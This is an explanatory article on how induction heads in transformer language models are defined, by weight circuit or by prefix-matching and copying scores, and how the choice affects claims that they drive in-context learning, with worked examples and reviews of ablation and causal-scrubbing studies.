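# What counts as an induction head, and how the definition affects claims about in-context learning

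## Attention heads, induction and the claim about in-context learning

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model (the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most chatbots since) that continues repeated patterns. If item A was followed by B earlier in a text, the head makes B more probable when A appears again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these components in very small models at the AI company Anthropic and named them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Language models also predict a text better as they receive more of it as input, without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Within three months of the first paper, much the same group proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large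 models.

### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Even a space can change how text is divided. Elhage and colleagues note that " Ralph" with a space in front is typically one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If one token's logit rises and the others stay the same, that token becomes more probable.

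The model holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text between input and logits. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Later layers can read whatever an earlier layer has added, so Elhage and colleagues treat the stream, which does no computing itself, as a communication channel.

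A standard layer consists of a set of attention heads working in parallel and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a "feedforward block"). Only the attention heads carry information between positions, always from earlier text to later text. The MLP transforms the vector at one position and adds the result back at that same position. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs, because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs. Their evidence therefore applies most directly to models without MLPs.

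Each part adds its output to the stream, so the final logits can be written as a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give this sum one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding, all multiplied by the "unembedding" matrix that converts vectors into logits. A head's term shows how much it adds directly to the logit of a particular token. It doesn't include the head's indirect effects, which come from changing what later layers compute.

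For a single head, the output at position *i* is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position *j*, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention that position *i* pays to position *j*. The attention weights come from

$$a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} X^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $X$ stacks the vectors of all positions up to *i* and $d_h$ is the head's internal dimension. In words: $W_Q$ makes a "query" from the current position, $W_K$ makes a "key" from each position up to and including it, and attention goes where query and key agree.

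The four matrices form two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make up the QK (query-key) circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still explains heads in these terms. The two circuits are separable. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can run an attention-only model once, record every head's attention pattern, and run the model again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

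This separation causes errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and so helps to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its output depends only on "keep", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

### Literal induction on one sentence

In the sentence "When the Dursleys slept, the Dursleys snored," Anthropic's models split "Dursleys" into three tokens: "D", "urs" and "leys". (The name comes from *Harry Potter*, whose first paragraph is a standard example in this research.) Given the text through the second "urs", the model must predict the next token.

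The induction head's QK circuit compares the current token, "urs", with the token before each earlier position. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has already written information about the preceding token into each position. The only match is the first "leys", which came right after the first "urs", so the head attends there. The OV circuit then reads the vector at that position and writes to the current position a vector that raises the logit of "leys", and the model completes the name correctly.

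The same steps ran earlier, when "the" led to "D" and "D" to "urs". When they run again after the second "leys", the head promotes "slept", but the sentence continues with "snored". In a real case reported by Olsson and colleagues, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" of the paragraph during the stretch of training in which induction heads formed, because "Dursley" had followed the earlier instances of "Mrs".

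The usual shorthand for the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. When both As are the same token and the head copies B exactly, the completion is called literal induction. If there is no earlier A, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the first token of the text and do nothing. Because the rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, it works on a string of random tokens repeated several times, where statistics about which words tend to follow which don't help.

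### Measuring in-context learning

Two common ways to measure in-context learning can give different results. The first is the token-loss difference. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Olsson and colleagues average the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th over many texts, and use the difference as the score. (They define it as the later loss minus the earlier, but mostly discuss it with the sign reversed, so that a bigger number means more learning.) The second measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly when the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word. Olsson and colleagues chose the first measure because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. They concede that it does not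 isolate specific behaviours. In their course notes, *Induction*, Demidov and Goswami (2024) also find it hard to interpret for concrete tasks, and they welcome later work that scores few-shot predictions.

After an early stage of training, the token-loss difference settles at roughly 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50. Oddly, Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same figure for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model is better at every position, but most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens, well before position 50, where the measure begins. They suggest that the same 0.4 nats may be harder to gain from a lower starting loss, which seems fair. Still, the score does not capture whatever lets a large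 model use the opening words of a text so much better than a small one.

To find out whether a head contributes to either measure, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution to the residual stream, and see how the measure changes. The simplest method, which Olsson and colleagues used, replaces the head's output with zeros. Other methods substitute the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into internal states it never reaches in ordinary use, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state rather than from losing the head. They also report that later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which makes it look less important than it was.

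In the ablations that Olsson and colleagues (2022) mainly report, later heads keep their original attention patterns, and only the information they pass on can change. An earlier head that contributes to induction only by shaping the induction head's attention pattern would therefore appear to contribute nothing in this test, even though the induction head could not have formed that pattern without it.

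Few-shot studies have also drawn attention to heads whose output carries a compact representation of the task in the prompt's examples. Todd, Li and colleagues described this phenomenon in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) calls the heads function vector heads (FV heads).

### The broad thesis and its evidence

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed a broad thesis with two parts. The first is that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" as the induction heads of two-layer models, but which complete patterns loosely: [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B "in some space", without having to match exactly. They call this "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" completion. For example, a head might find the French counterpart of the current English word, attend to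 the French word after it, and raise the probability of that word's English translation. The second part is that "these circuits implement most in-context learning in large models".

They hedge it heavily. The evidence is "preliminary and indirect", the hypothesis "very broad", and the case, on their own estimate, relatively strong but not conclusive. They also separate the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning from the claim that they contribute the *majority*, and grade their best evidence for each:

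| | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contributes majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The bottom right cell is the broad thesis.

The causal grades rest mainly on ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from models of one to six layers, at many points in training. In the attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from the induction heads. They drew a weaker conclusion for small models with MLPs, because in-context learning there could also arise from interactions between MLPs and attention, which removing single heads does not isolate.

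Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute required grows faster than model size. Their evidence for these models is mainly about timing. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appear in the same window. This pattern holds across dozens of models and is hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence is weaker for the large models because they had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots of the whole training run. They also note that the two changes could have a common cause. A model may first learn to make heads in different layers work together at this point, which would make induction heads possible, along with any number of other mechanisms that need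 more than one layer.

Besides comparing timing, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head's key could blend in the key of the previous token, which allows induction with a single layer. One-layer models, which normally don't show the jump in in-context learning, then showed it, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in a small model. It is much weaker evidence about what else a forty-layer model might be doing, and Olsson and colleagues grade it as weak for large models.

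The more modest claim about large models also has some mechanistic support. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy repeated text and also do more abstract tasks, and argues that the copying mechanism known from small models would extend naturally to the more abstract tasks. A few examples can show that induction heads do some in-context learning, but not what fraction of it they do.

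Whether the thesis is true depends on which heads count as "induction heads". Olsson and colleagues admit that the 2021 paper was "a bit vague" about this, because it used the term for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In the 2022 paper, they define an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that matches and copies on repeated random tokens, and they find such heads by scoring them. But they state the thesis in terms of mechanism, and of completions in which neither the match nor the copy has to be exact.

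These descriptions may not apply to the same heads. A head could copy random tokens by a mechanism other than the one in the two-layer models. Another could match French words with English ones but do badly on random tokens, which have no meaning to match. Under a strict definition, fewer heads count as induction heads, so the claim that they account for "most" in-context learning is easier to refute. Loosening the definition adds heads and can only raise the share of in-context learning attributed to them. If the definition includes any head that uses earlier text to predict something similar later, it is hard to see what experiment could count against the claim.

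## Induction heads defined by their circuit

The strictest definition of an induction head is based on its weights. Under this circuit definition, a head qualifies if its weights, together with those of earlier heads, implement the match-and-copy procedure that Elhage and colleagues worked out in a two-layer attention-only model. One earlier head, the previous-token head, records the preceding token at each position.

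### Five tokens, step by step

If each word in the sequence "tin oak fig rye oak" is one token, then in the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B], A is "oak" and B is "fig", so the model should predict "fig".

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and adds a copy of what it finds there to the residual stream. The copy goes into different directions of the vector from the token's own embedding, so both stay readable. After this step the stream holds:

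| Position | Token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tin | nothing |
| 2 | oak | tin |
| 3 | fig | oak |
| 4 | rye | fig |
| 5 | oak | rye |

The induction head now runs at position 5, where its query comes from the current token, "oak". Its keys come from the right-hand column, where only position 3 has "oak". Suppose a match scores 6 and anything else scores 0 (the numbers are invented). The softmax then gives position 3 a weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or about 0.99, and the other four positions share the remaining 0.01.

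The head attends to position 3, so its OV circuit reads the token there, "fig", and raises that token's logit. If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, "fig" gains about 4.95. This multiplies its probability relative to any word outside the sequence by roughly 140.

The match depends only on A, the "oak" just before position 3, and the copy depends only on B, the token at position 3. If position 3 held "yew" instead of "fig", the head would still attend there and would promote "yew".

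Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. Heads can also combine through the query (Q-composition) or the value (V-composition). V-composition changes what information a head moves rather than where it attends. A one-layer model has no earlier head, so the vector for "fig" would contain nothing about "oak", and the second "oak" would have nothing to match.

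### Reading the match from the weights

Elhage and colleagues check for this circuit by multiplying the weight matrices along the path from tokens to attention scores. If the previous-token head attends entirely to the token before, the path adds the following amount to the score that position *i* gives to position *j* (leaving out scaling):

$$s_{ij} = t_i\, W\, t_{j-1}^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W = W_E\, W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}\, (W_V^{\text{prev}} W_O^{\text{prev}})^{\mathsf T}\, W_E^{\mathsf T}$$

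Here $t_i$ is a row of zeros except for a 1 marking the token at position *i*, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and "prev" marks the weights of the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues write the same term as $\text{Id} \otimes h_{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. "Id", the identity, means the query side comes straight from the current token. $h_{\text{prev}}$ means the key side comes through a previous-token head, and $W$ scores each pairing of the two sides.

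$W$ is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "oak" and column "oak" is the amount that a current "oak" adds to the attention score for any position just after an earlier "oak". If the table matched tokens perfectly, the large numbers would all lie on the diagonal. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarise the table by its eigenvalues.

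An eigenvector of $W$ is a mixture of tokens $v$ that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that $Wv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by $v^{\mathsf T}$ gives

$$v^{\mathsf T} W v = \lambda\, \lVert v \rVert^2$$

The left side is the attention score when the same mixture is both query and key. This score has the same sign as $\lambda$. A positive score increases the mixture's attention to itself, which Olsson and colleagues call "same-matching", and a negative score reduces it. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is the sum of every token's score with itself.

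Three tables for a vocabulary of two tokens make this concrete:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the left table, each token scores 3 with itself and 1 with the other, and the eigenvalues are 4 and 2. The middle table has these scores the wrong way round, and its eigenvalues are 4 and −2.

### Reading the copy from the weights

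The same reasoning applies to the OV circuit. Its table, $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ (where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix), has a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token whose logit it might change. A copying head should raise the logit of whatever it attends to. The copying measure is

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k \lvert\lambda_k\rvert}$$

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix has about equal numbers of each, so it scores close to 0. The left matrix above scores 1 when read as an OV table, and the middle one scores 1/3.

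The right-hand matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it scores a perfect 1 on the measure even though its second token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and say only that positive eigenvalues mean a matrix is copying "on average". They also tried other measures, such as how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other, but found none fully robust. They kept the eigenvalue measure because its results matched inspection by hand.

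What should count as copying is also not obvious. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than a token. This helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

Copying alone also doesn't make a head an induction head. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads copied strongly by the eigenvalue measure, but no one-layer model of this kind can contain the induction circuit. A head has to pass the tests for both the QK term and the OV circuit. In the two-layer model, all the heads they had identified as induction heads did, with strongly positive eigenvalues in both.

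The paper selected these heads for their strong K-composition, and it discusses whether testing the K-composition term is therefore circular. Its argument that the test is not circular is convincing. A strong connection between two heads could have had negative eigenvalues or a mix of positive and negative ones, and nothing about the selection made the heads' OV circuits likely to copy.

### Other circuits with the same behaviour

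A previous-token head and an induction head are the minimum needed for induction, but trained models often use more. In the sequence "red oak fig tin oak rye red oak", a head that matches only the current token matches both earlier occurrences of "oak", so it does not distinguish "fig" from "rye" as the next token. If it also matched the preceding "red", it would favor "fig". This requires an earlier head that attends two tokens back, so that the position of "fig" carries "red" as well as "oak". The query at the final "oak" must also include "red". Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose.

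Their original diagram of the model they examined most closely showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and no other significant composition. They later found that, because of a bug, their software had been measuring a quantity that responds strongly to the induction circuit and filters out other connections. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

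One earlier head can serve several induction heads, and one induction head can draw on several earlier ones. A definition that describes a pair of heads doesn't explain why models form more than one induction head or how these heads depend on each other. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (Singh et al., 2024) studies both questions and notes that relatively little was known about them.

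Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 uses a different, "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, which works with positions instead of the identity of the previous token. In "tin oak fig rye oak", an earlier head attends from the second "oak" to the first and copies back its position, 2. The induction head shifts this position forward by one in its query, so it attends to position 3 and copies "fig". A model can easily learn this shift when position vectors follow sine waves, because moving by one position then rotates the vector, and a single matrix can perform the rotation.

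This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the query and leaves the keys alone. It works only if the residual stream contains position information that a head can copy. GPT-2 adds this information to the stream at the start. Anthropic's models supplied it only when computing queries and keys, so heads could use it to decide where to attend but could not pass it on. The widely used rotary position encoding also keeps it out of the stream. The explainer *Induction heads* adds that a model could in theory compute positions and use those, though its author knew of no evidence that any model does.

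On any text with a single earlier match, the two mechanisms would make the same prediction, but their weights would differ. A head that relied wholly on pointer arithmetic would not be expected to pass the $\text{Id} \otimes h_{\text{prev}} \otimes W$ test, and removing the previous-token heads should not affect it. So either GPT-2's heads are not induction heads, or the circuit definition is a list of acceptable circuits. Elhage and colleagues take the second view, calling pointer arithmetic another algorithm for implementing induction heads. This is reasonable, but the list then needs a criterion for inclusion, and the natural one is that the circuit produces the right behaviour.

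### The circuit under ideal conditions

When a task requires only induction, training can produce the minimal circuit almost exactly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head in each layer. The input listed items, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the items, and the model had to give that item's label.

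Muşat and colleagues rewrote the trained weights so that each row and column represented a token or a position, either the original or a copy made by one of the heads. In each layer, a single diagonal line of large values stood out. In the first layer, this line linked each position to the previous one. In the second, it linked the current token to the first head's copy of an identical token. In the output layer, it linked the token that the second head had retrieved to that token's logit. The weights of the whole model therefore show the three steps of the "oak" example.

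Muşat and colleagues then simplified the architecture so that each layer's output sat beside the earlier information instead of being added to it, and analysed how the circuit forms. They prove that only 19 independent quantities can change during training, however many parameters the model has, if training starts from zero weights and uses the average over all possible data, and if the data favour no particular direction. In experiments, only three of the 19 ended up large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier copy, and the third makes the model output that label. When they held the other 16 at zero, the induction head still formed, and did so slightly sooner.

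These experiments are strong evidence that the two-head circuit is sufficient and that ordinary training can find it. They are weaker evidence about language, because the model was trained only on the final label and had nothing else to learn, while the same two layers trained on language would also have to handle grammar, common phrases and punctuation.

### How much the circuit explains in natural text

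Adam Scherlis, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested the account on two-layer attention-only models in a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced a head's real attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much this recovered of the loss difference between the intact model and the model with that head ablated. Replacing the previous-token head's pattern with perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference.

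The induction head was harder to imitate. Scherlis used a simple rule that attended to the token after an exact earlier match, or to the first token of the text if there was none. This recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match two-token prefixes recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained. He also found that the OV circuit did some fuzzy matching between tokens with similar meanings, so even here the copying was not strictly literal.

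Scherlis's test shows where a head attends, but not whether the model computes that attention pattern in the way the circuit definition requires. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* offers a more demanding method for testing this. The researchers start from a hypothesis about which information each part of the model uses. They then replace everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations the model produced on another text, chosen at random. Unlike zeros or averages, these are activations the model really produces, and they differ only in being unrelated to the current text. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should predict as well as before.

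*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two second-layer heads look like induction heads. The paper measures loss only at tokens after which induction tends to help more than knowing common word pairs. The loss is 0.160 in the intact model and 0.213 when the two heads' outputs come from another text. The paper then measures how much of this 0.053 gap each hypothesis can recover.

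The standard account claims that an induction head's queries depend only on the embedding of the current token, its keys only on the previous-token head, and its values only on the embedding of the attended token. The first row of the table shows how well these claims held up, individually and then together. The other rows show successive refinements.

| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
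|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also using the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaving the previous-token head and three "self-attending" heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As the 76% version, but with self-attending heads treated in queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
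| Also allowing for unusual cases in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The researchers call the standard account "quite incorrect" for these heads because it scores only 35%, but some of the shortfall may have little to do with the algorithm. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its vector in a predictable way. The induction heads have presumably learned to read the changed vector, but under the standard hypothesis they receive the raw embedding. Restoring only the average effect of the first-layer heads, with no information about how their attention varies from text to text, raises the figure from 35% to 62%.

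The self-attending heads are a similar case. They attend to every copy of the current token, so at "oak" they retrieve more information about "oak". A hypothesis that omits them fails to describe how the model represents the current token, but the model is still matching "oak" with "oak".

By contrast, the gain from using three tokens instead of one is a real departure from the minimal circuit, and it fits Scherlis's result with longer prefixes. The exceptions in the last row also fit that result. They come from irregularities in the previous-token head. In "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops.

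These percentages are not true fractions, and can exceed 100% or fall below zero. They come from one small model and from tokens that favour induction, and the researchers report lower figures when they include all tokens. The 35% does not contradict Scherlis's 65%, because he supplied the attention pattern directly, while the scrubbing experiments made the model compute it from restricted information.

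The two heads in Redwood's model seem to mostly match and copy, but they do so through more connections than the minimal two-head circuit contains. They don't count as induction heads if that circuit must account for nearly everything a head does. They do count if the circuit only has to be present and important, but then someone has to decide how important it must be.

### Why the weight test did not settle the matter in large models

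Olsson and colleagues extended the QK test to deeper models. For each head, they measured how much attention every head in earlier layers pays to the previous token. They then calculated the matrix $W$ for each pairing with an earlier head, averaged these matrices, giving the most weight to those from the best previous-token heads, and took the trace of the result. In small models, the trace agreed well with how the heads behaved.

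They calculated it for their larger models too, but didn't use it to decide which heads to call induction heads. The formula for $W$ follows one path, from the token embeddings through a single earlier head. In a standard transformer, an MLP may alter the vector at a position before either head reads it. MLPs are nonlinear, so no fixed matrix describes what they do to every text, and multiplying the weights along a path no longer gives the path's effect. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLPs also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention adds complications too, because the number of possible two-head chains grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head chains grows with the cube.

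In a forty-layer model, a high trace would still be evidence that the simple circuit exists, but a low one would mean very little, because the head might match tokens after an MLP has processed them or through a longer chain of heads.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large models form many induction heads, and that the basic building block is again K-composition with a previous-token head, but they did not analyse any large model in that paper. A few months later, Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. They only hypothesised that the more abstract heads use more complicated QK terms and match features of language instead of exact tokens. They defined induction heads by what the heads do because they had no reliable way to recognise the circuit in the models they most wanted to explain.

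## Induction heads defined by scores on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors, both of which a head must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means that the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second is copying, which means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The definition does not depend on weights, layers or earlier heads, so it includes heads that use pointer arithmetic as well as those that use the two-head circuit.

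Anyone who can run a model and record what its heads do can apply these tests. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in two publicly available models, GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He also gave the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice. In GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, one head in layer 21 attended from nearly every token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first copy.

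Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens for the definition because, in ordinary text, a head can attend to the right token without using what followed the current token earlier. Suppose a text contains "keep calm" and, later, "keep" again. A head that attends to any earlier word that commonly follows "keep" could copy "calm" without using the fact that it came after "keep" in this text. Attending to common followers doesn't help on random tokens.

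### Computing the two scores

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. They repeat the sequence four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. The score is the head's average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier copies, averaged over ten such examples. Without the start token, some heads that match prefixes in real text would get anomalously low scores.

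A shorter string is enough to show the calculation. Take "tin oak fig", written twice after a start token, and suppose that a head's attention from the second copy looks like this (the numbers are invented, and bold marks the right target in each row):

| Attention from | start | tin | oak | fig | tin (2nd) | oak (2nd) | fig (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tin (2nd) | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
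| oak (2nd) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| fig (2nd) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.25** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Oak" followed the first "tin", "fig" followed the first "oak", and the second "tin" followed the first "fig". The score is the average attention to these three targets:

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.60 + 0.25}{3} = 0.55$$

With four copies, a token in the last copy has three right targets. Olsson and colleagues describe the score as the average of all the relevant attention values. Taken literally, this gives only 0.5 to a head that splits all its attention evenly among the right targets, because each of the three targets in the last copy gets only a third. Adding up the values for each token before averaging gives the same head a score of 1.

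The copying test uses 25 random tokens without repetition. Olsson and colleagues multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on every logit. They subtract the mean effect, since adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves the amounts by which the head raises tokens above the average. The score is based on the ratio between the amount for the attended token and the amount for all tokens in the string. They give the range of this ratio as 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one, and stretch it to run from −1 to 1. (A simple share would go up to 1, so the denominator may count the attended token twice.)

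A copying score of zero is well above chance, since a head that raised the logits of all 25 tokens equally would have a ratio of about 0.04 and a score near −0.85. Because of the ReLU, a head that lowers the attended token's logit scores −1, the same as a head that leaves that logit unchanged and raises others.

The definition requires copying on a repeated sequence, but the copying test uses a sequence without repetition, so an induction head has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues also left out the start token in this test, an omission they call a mistake. The test therefore measures what a head writes about whichever tokens it attends to. They treat copying as a property of the OV circuit and prefix matching as a property of the QK circuit, which makes it reasonable to test the two on different strings. This approach assumes that the head would write much the same thing about a token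 it had found by matching.

### The wording of the definition

The current definition reverses the order of the tokens. Under it, induction heads attend to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". In "tin oak fig tin oak", the current token is the second "oak", so this wording picks out "tin", which comes before the first "oak". An induction head actually attends to "fig", which comes after it. The original wording, "preceded by", was therefore correct, but the paper's change log lists it as an error and dates the replacement to 20 September 2022.

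The intention is clear from the next sentence, where the head attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next". But the reversal also appears in the description of the scoring procedure, where the targets are the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". In the table above, those would be the start token, the first "tin" and the first "oak", and the score would drop from 0.55 to about 0.07. The two-head circuit could not find such targets in the first copy, because the model computes the vector at the first "tin" before "oak" appears, so nothing at that position can match "oak".

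The phrase "and/or recent" includes heads that match several preceding tokens, which Olsson and colleagues say they often saw. The test does not distinguish these heads from those that match only one token. If no token occurs twice within the string, matches of every length lead to the same target.

### Agreement with the weights

Olsson and colleagues checked both the prefix-matching score and the copying score against the weights. They found that the copying score correlates well with the eigenvalue measure of the OV circuit.

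They report both checks for small attention-only models, where researchers can read the circuit directly and so have the least need for a behavioural test. The agreement supports using the scores in place of the circuit definition in those models, but not in the large models for which they introduced the behavioural definition. Even in small models, the two definitions can disagree about heads with middling scores when the correlation across all heads is good.

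The copying score probably also misses more in large models, because it measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. In the small attention-only models, heads with high prefix-matching scores are in the last layer, so their output can go only to the logits. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads are in the first half of the layers, so many later layers can transform their output.

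### Scores that leave out copying

Several later studies dropped the copying test. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt use a score in the style of TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining the internals of language models. The score averages a head's attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, as in the "tin oak fig" table, and does not measure what the head writes.

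Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, argue for doing this. They compare induction heads with "repetition neurons", MLP units that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. To find these neurons, they took 1,000 texts in which the model had fallen into repetition and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with that over the 30 tokens after. They identified induction heads by prefix matching alone.

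Doan and colleagues rely on a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads from a model, starting with those that copied least. Total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals. If a few heads did nearly all the copying, removing the weakest copiers would have reduced the total very little at first. Doan and colleagues conclude that copying is spread over nearly all heads, so a copying score does not single out induction heads as clearly as prefix matching does.

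This is a good argument against using a copying score on its own, and the earlier finding that 10 of 12 heads in the one-layer model copied strongly supports the same conclusion. But the 2022 definition requires both prefix matching and copying, and the argument doesn't show that every head with a high prefix-matching score also copies. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially among the highest scorers. Leaving out the copying test therefore probably changes little for the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Among lower-scoring heads, it could admit some that attend to the right token but don't copy it.

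Doan and colleagues also get the direction wrong in one of their two descriptions of the score. They first define it, correctly, as attention to tokens identical to the one the model should generate next. They then describe the calculation as the attention each token places on its own previous occurrence. In the "tin oak fig" table, this means attention from "tin" to "tin" and from "oak" to "oak", which would give a score of 0.05. Their code may well be correct, but a reader who rebuilt the score from the second description would be looking for heads that find duplicates.

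### A test of the attention-only measure

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, compared an attention-only measure with one that includes the head's output. They wanted to find which training texts cause an induction head to form. They used four small Pythia models, whose training data is public and in a known order. For each text, they estimated how much a chosen head would strengthen if that text counted slightly more in training.

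This requires a measure of the head's strength. Their main choice is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token on repeated random strings:

$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t^{(m)} \cdot u_{y_t^{(m)}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of strings and $r_t$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$. The token $y_t$ is the one that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and $u_{y_t}$ is its column in the unembedding matrix. Usually, $f$ is large only if the head both attends to the right token and raises its logit. The alternative, a prefix-matching score, depends only on where the head attends.

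Chen and colleagues retrained the models with extra copies of the texts they had selected. Texts selected with the logit measure sped up the head's formation more than texts selected with the attention-only measure did. They infer that the value and output matrices matter for identifying the texts that promote induction.

The result concerns the selection of training data, so it does not contradict Doan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues use prefix-matching scores to decide which heads to study, and another of their experiments supports that practice. They built strings containing a random triple A B C, some filler and then A B again, and measured how much the logit of C fell when they zeroed the chosen head in Pythia-14M. During training, this drop grew in the same window as the prefix-matching score, and both measures ranked the versions of the training run in the same order.

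In that head, the ability to find the right token and the ability to promote it developed together. But this is only one head in a model with 24, and it was chosen for its high score, so the experiment can't show how often a high-scoring head fails to copy. On the present evidence, prefix matching is a reasonable way to find candidate induction heads, but a poorer measure of what they contribute.

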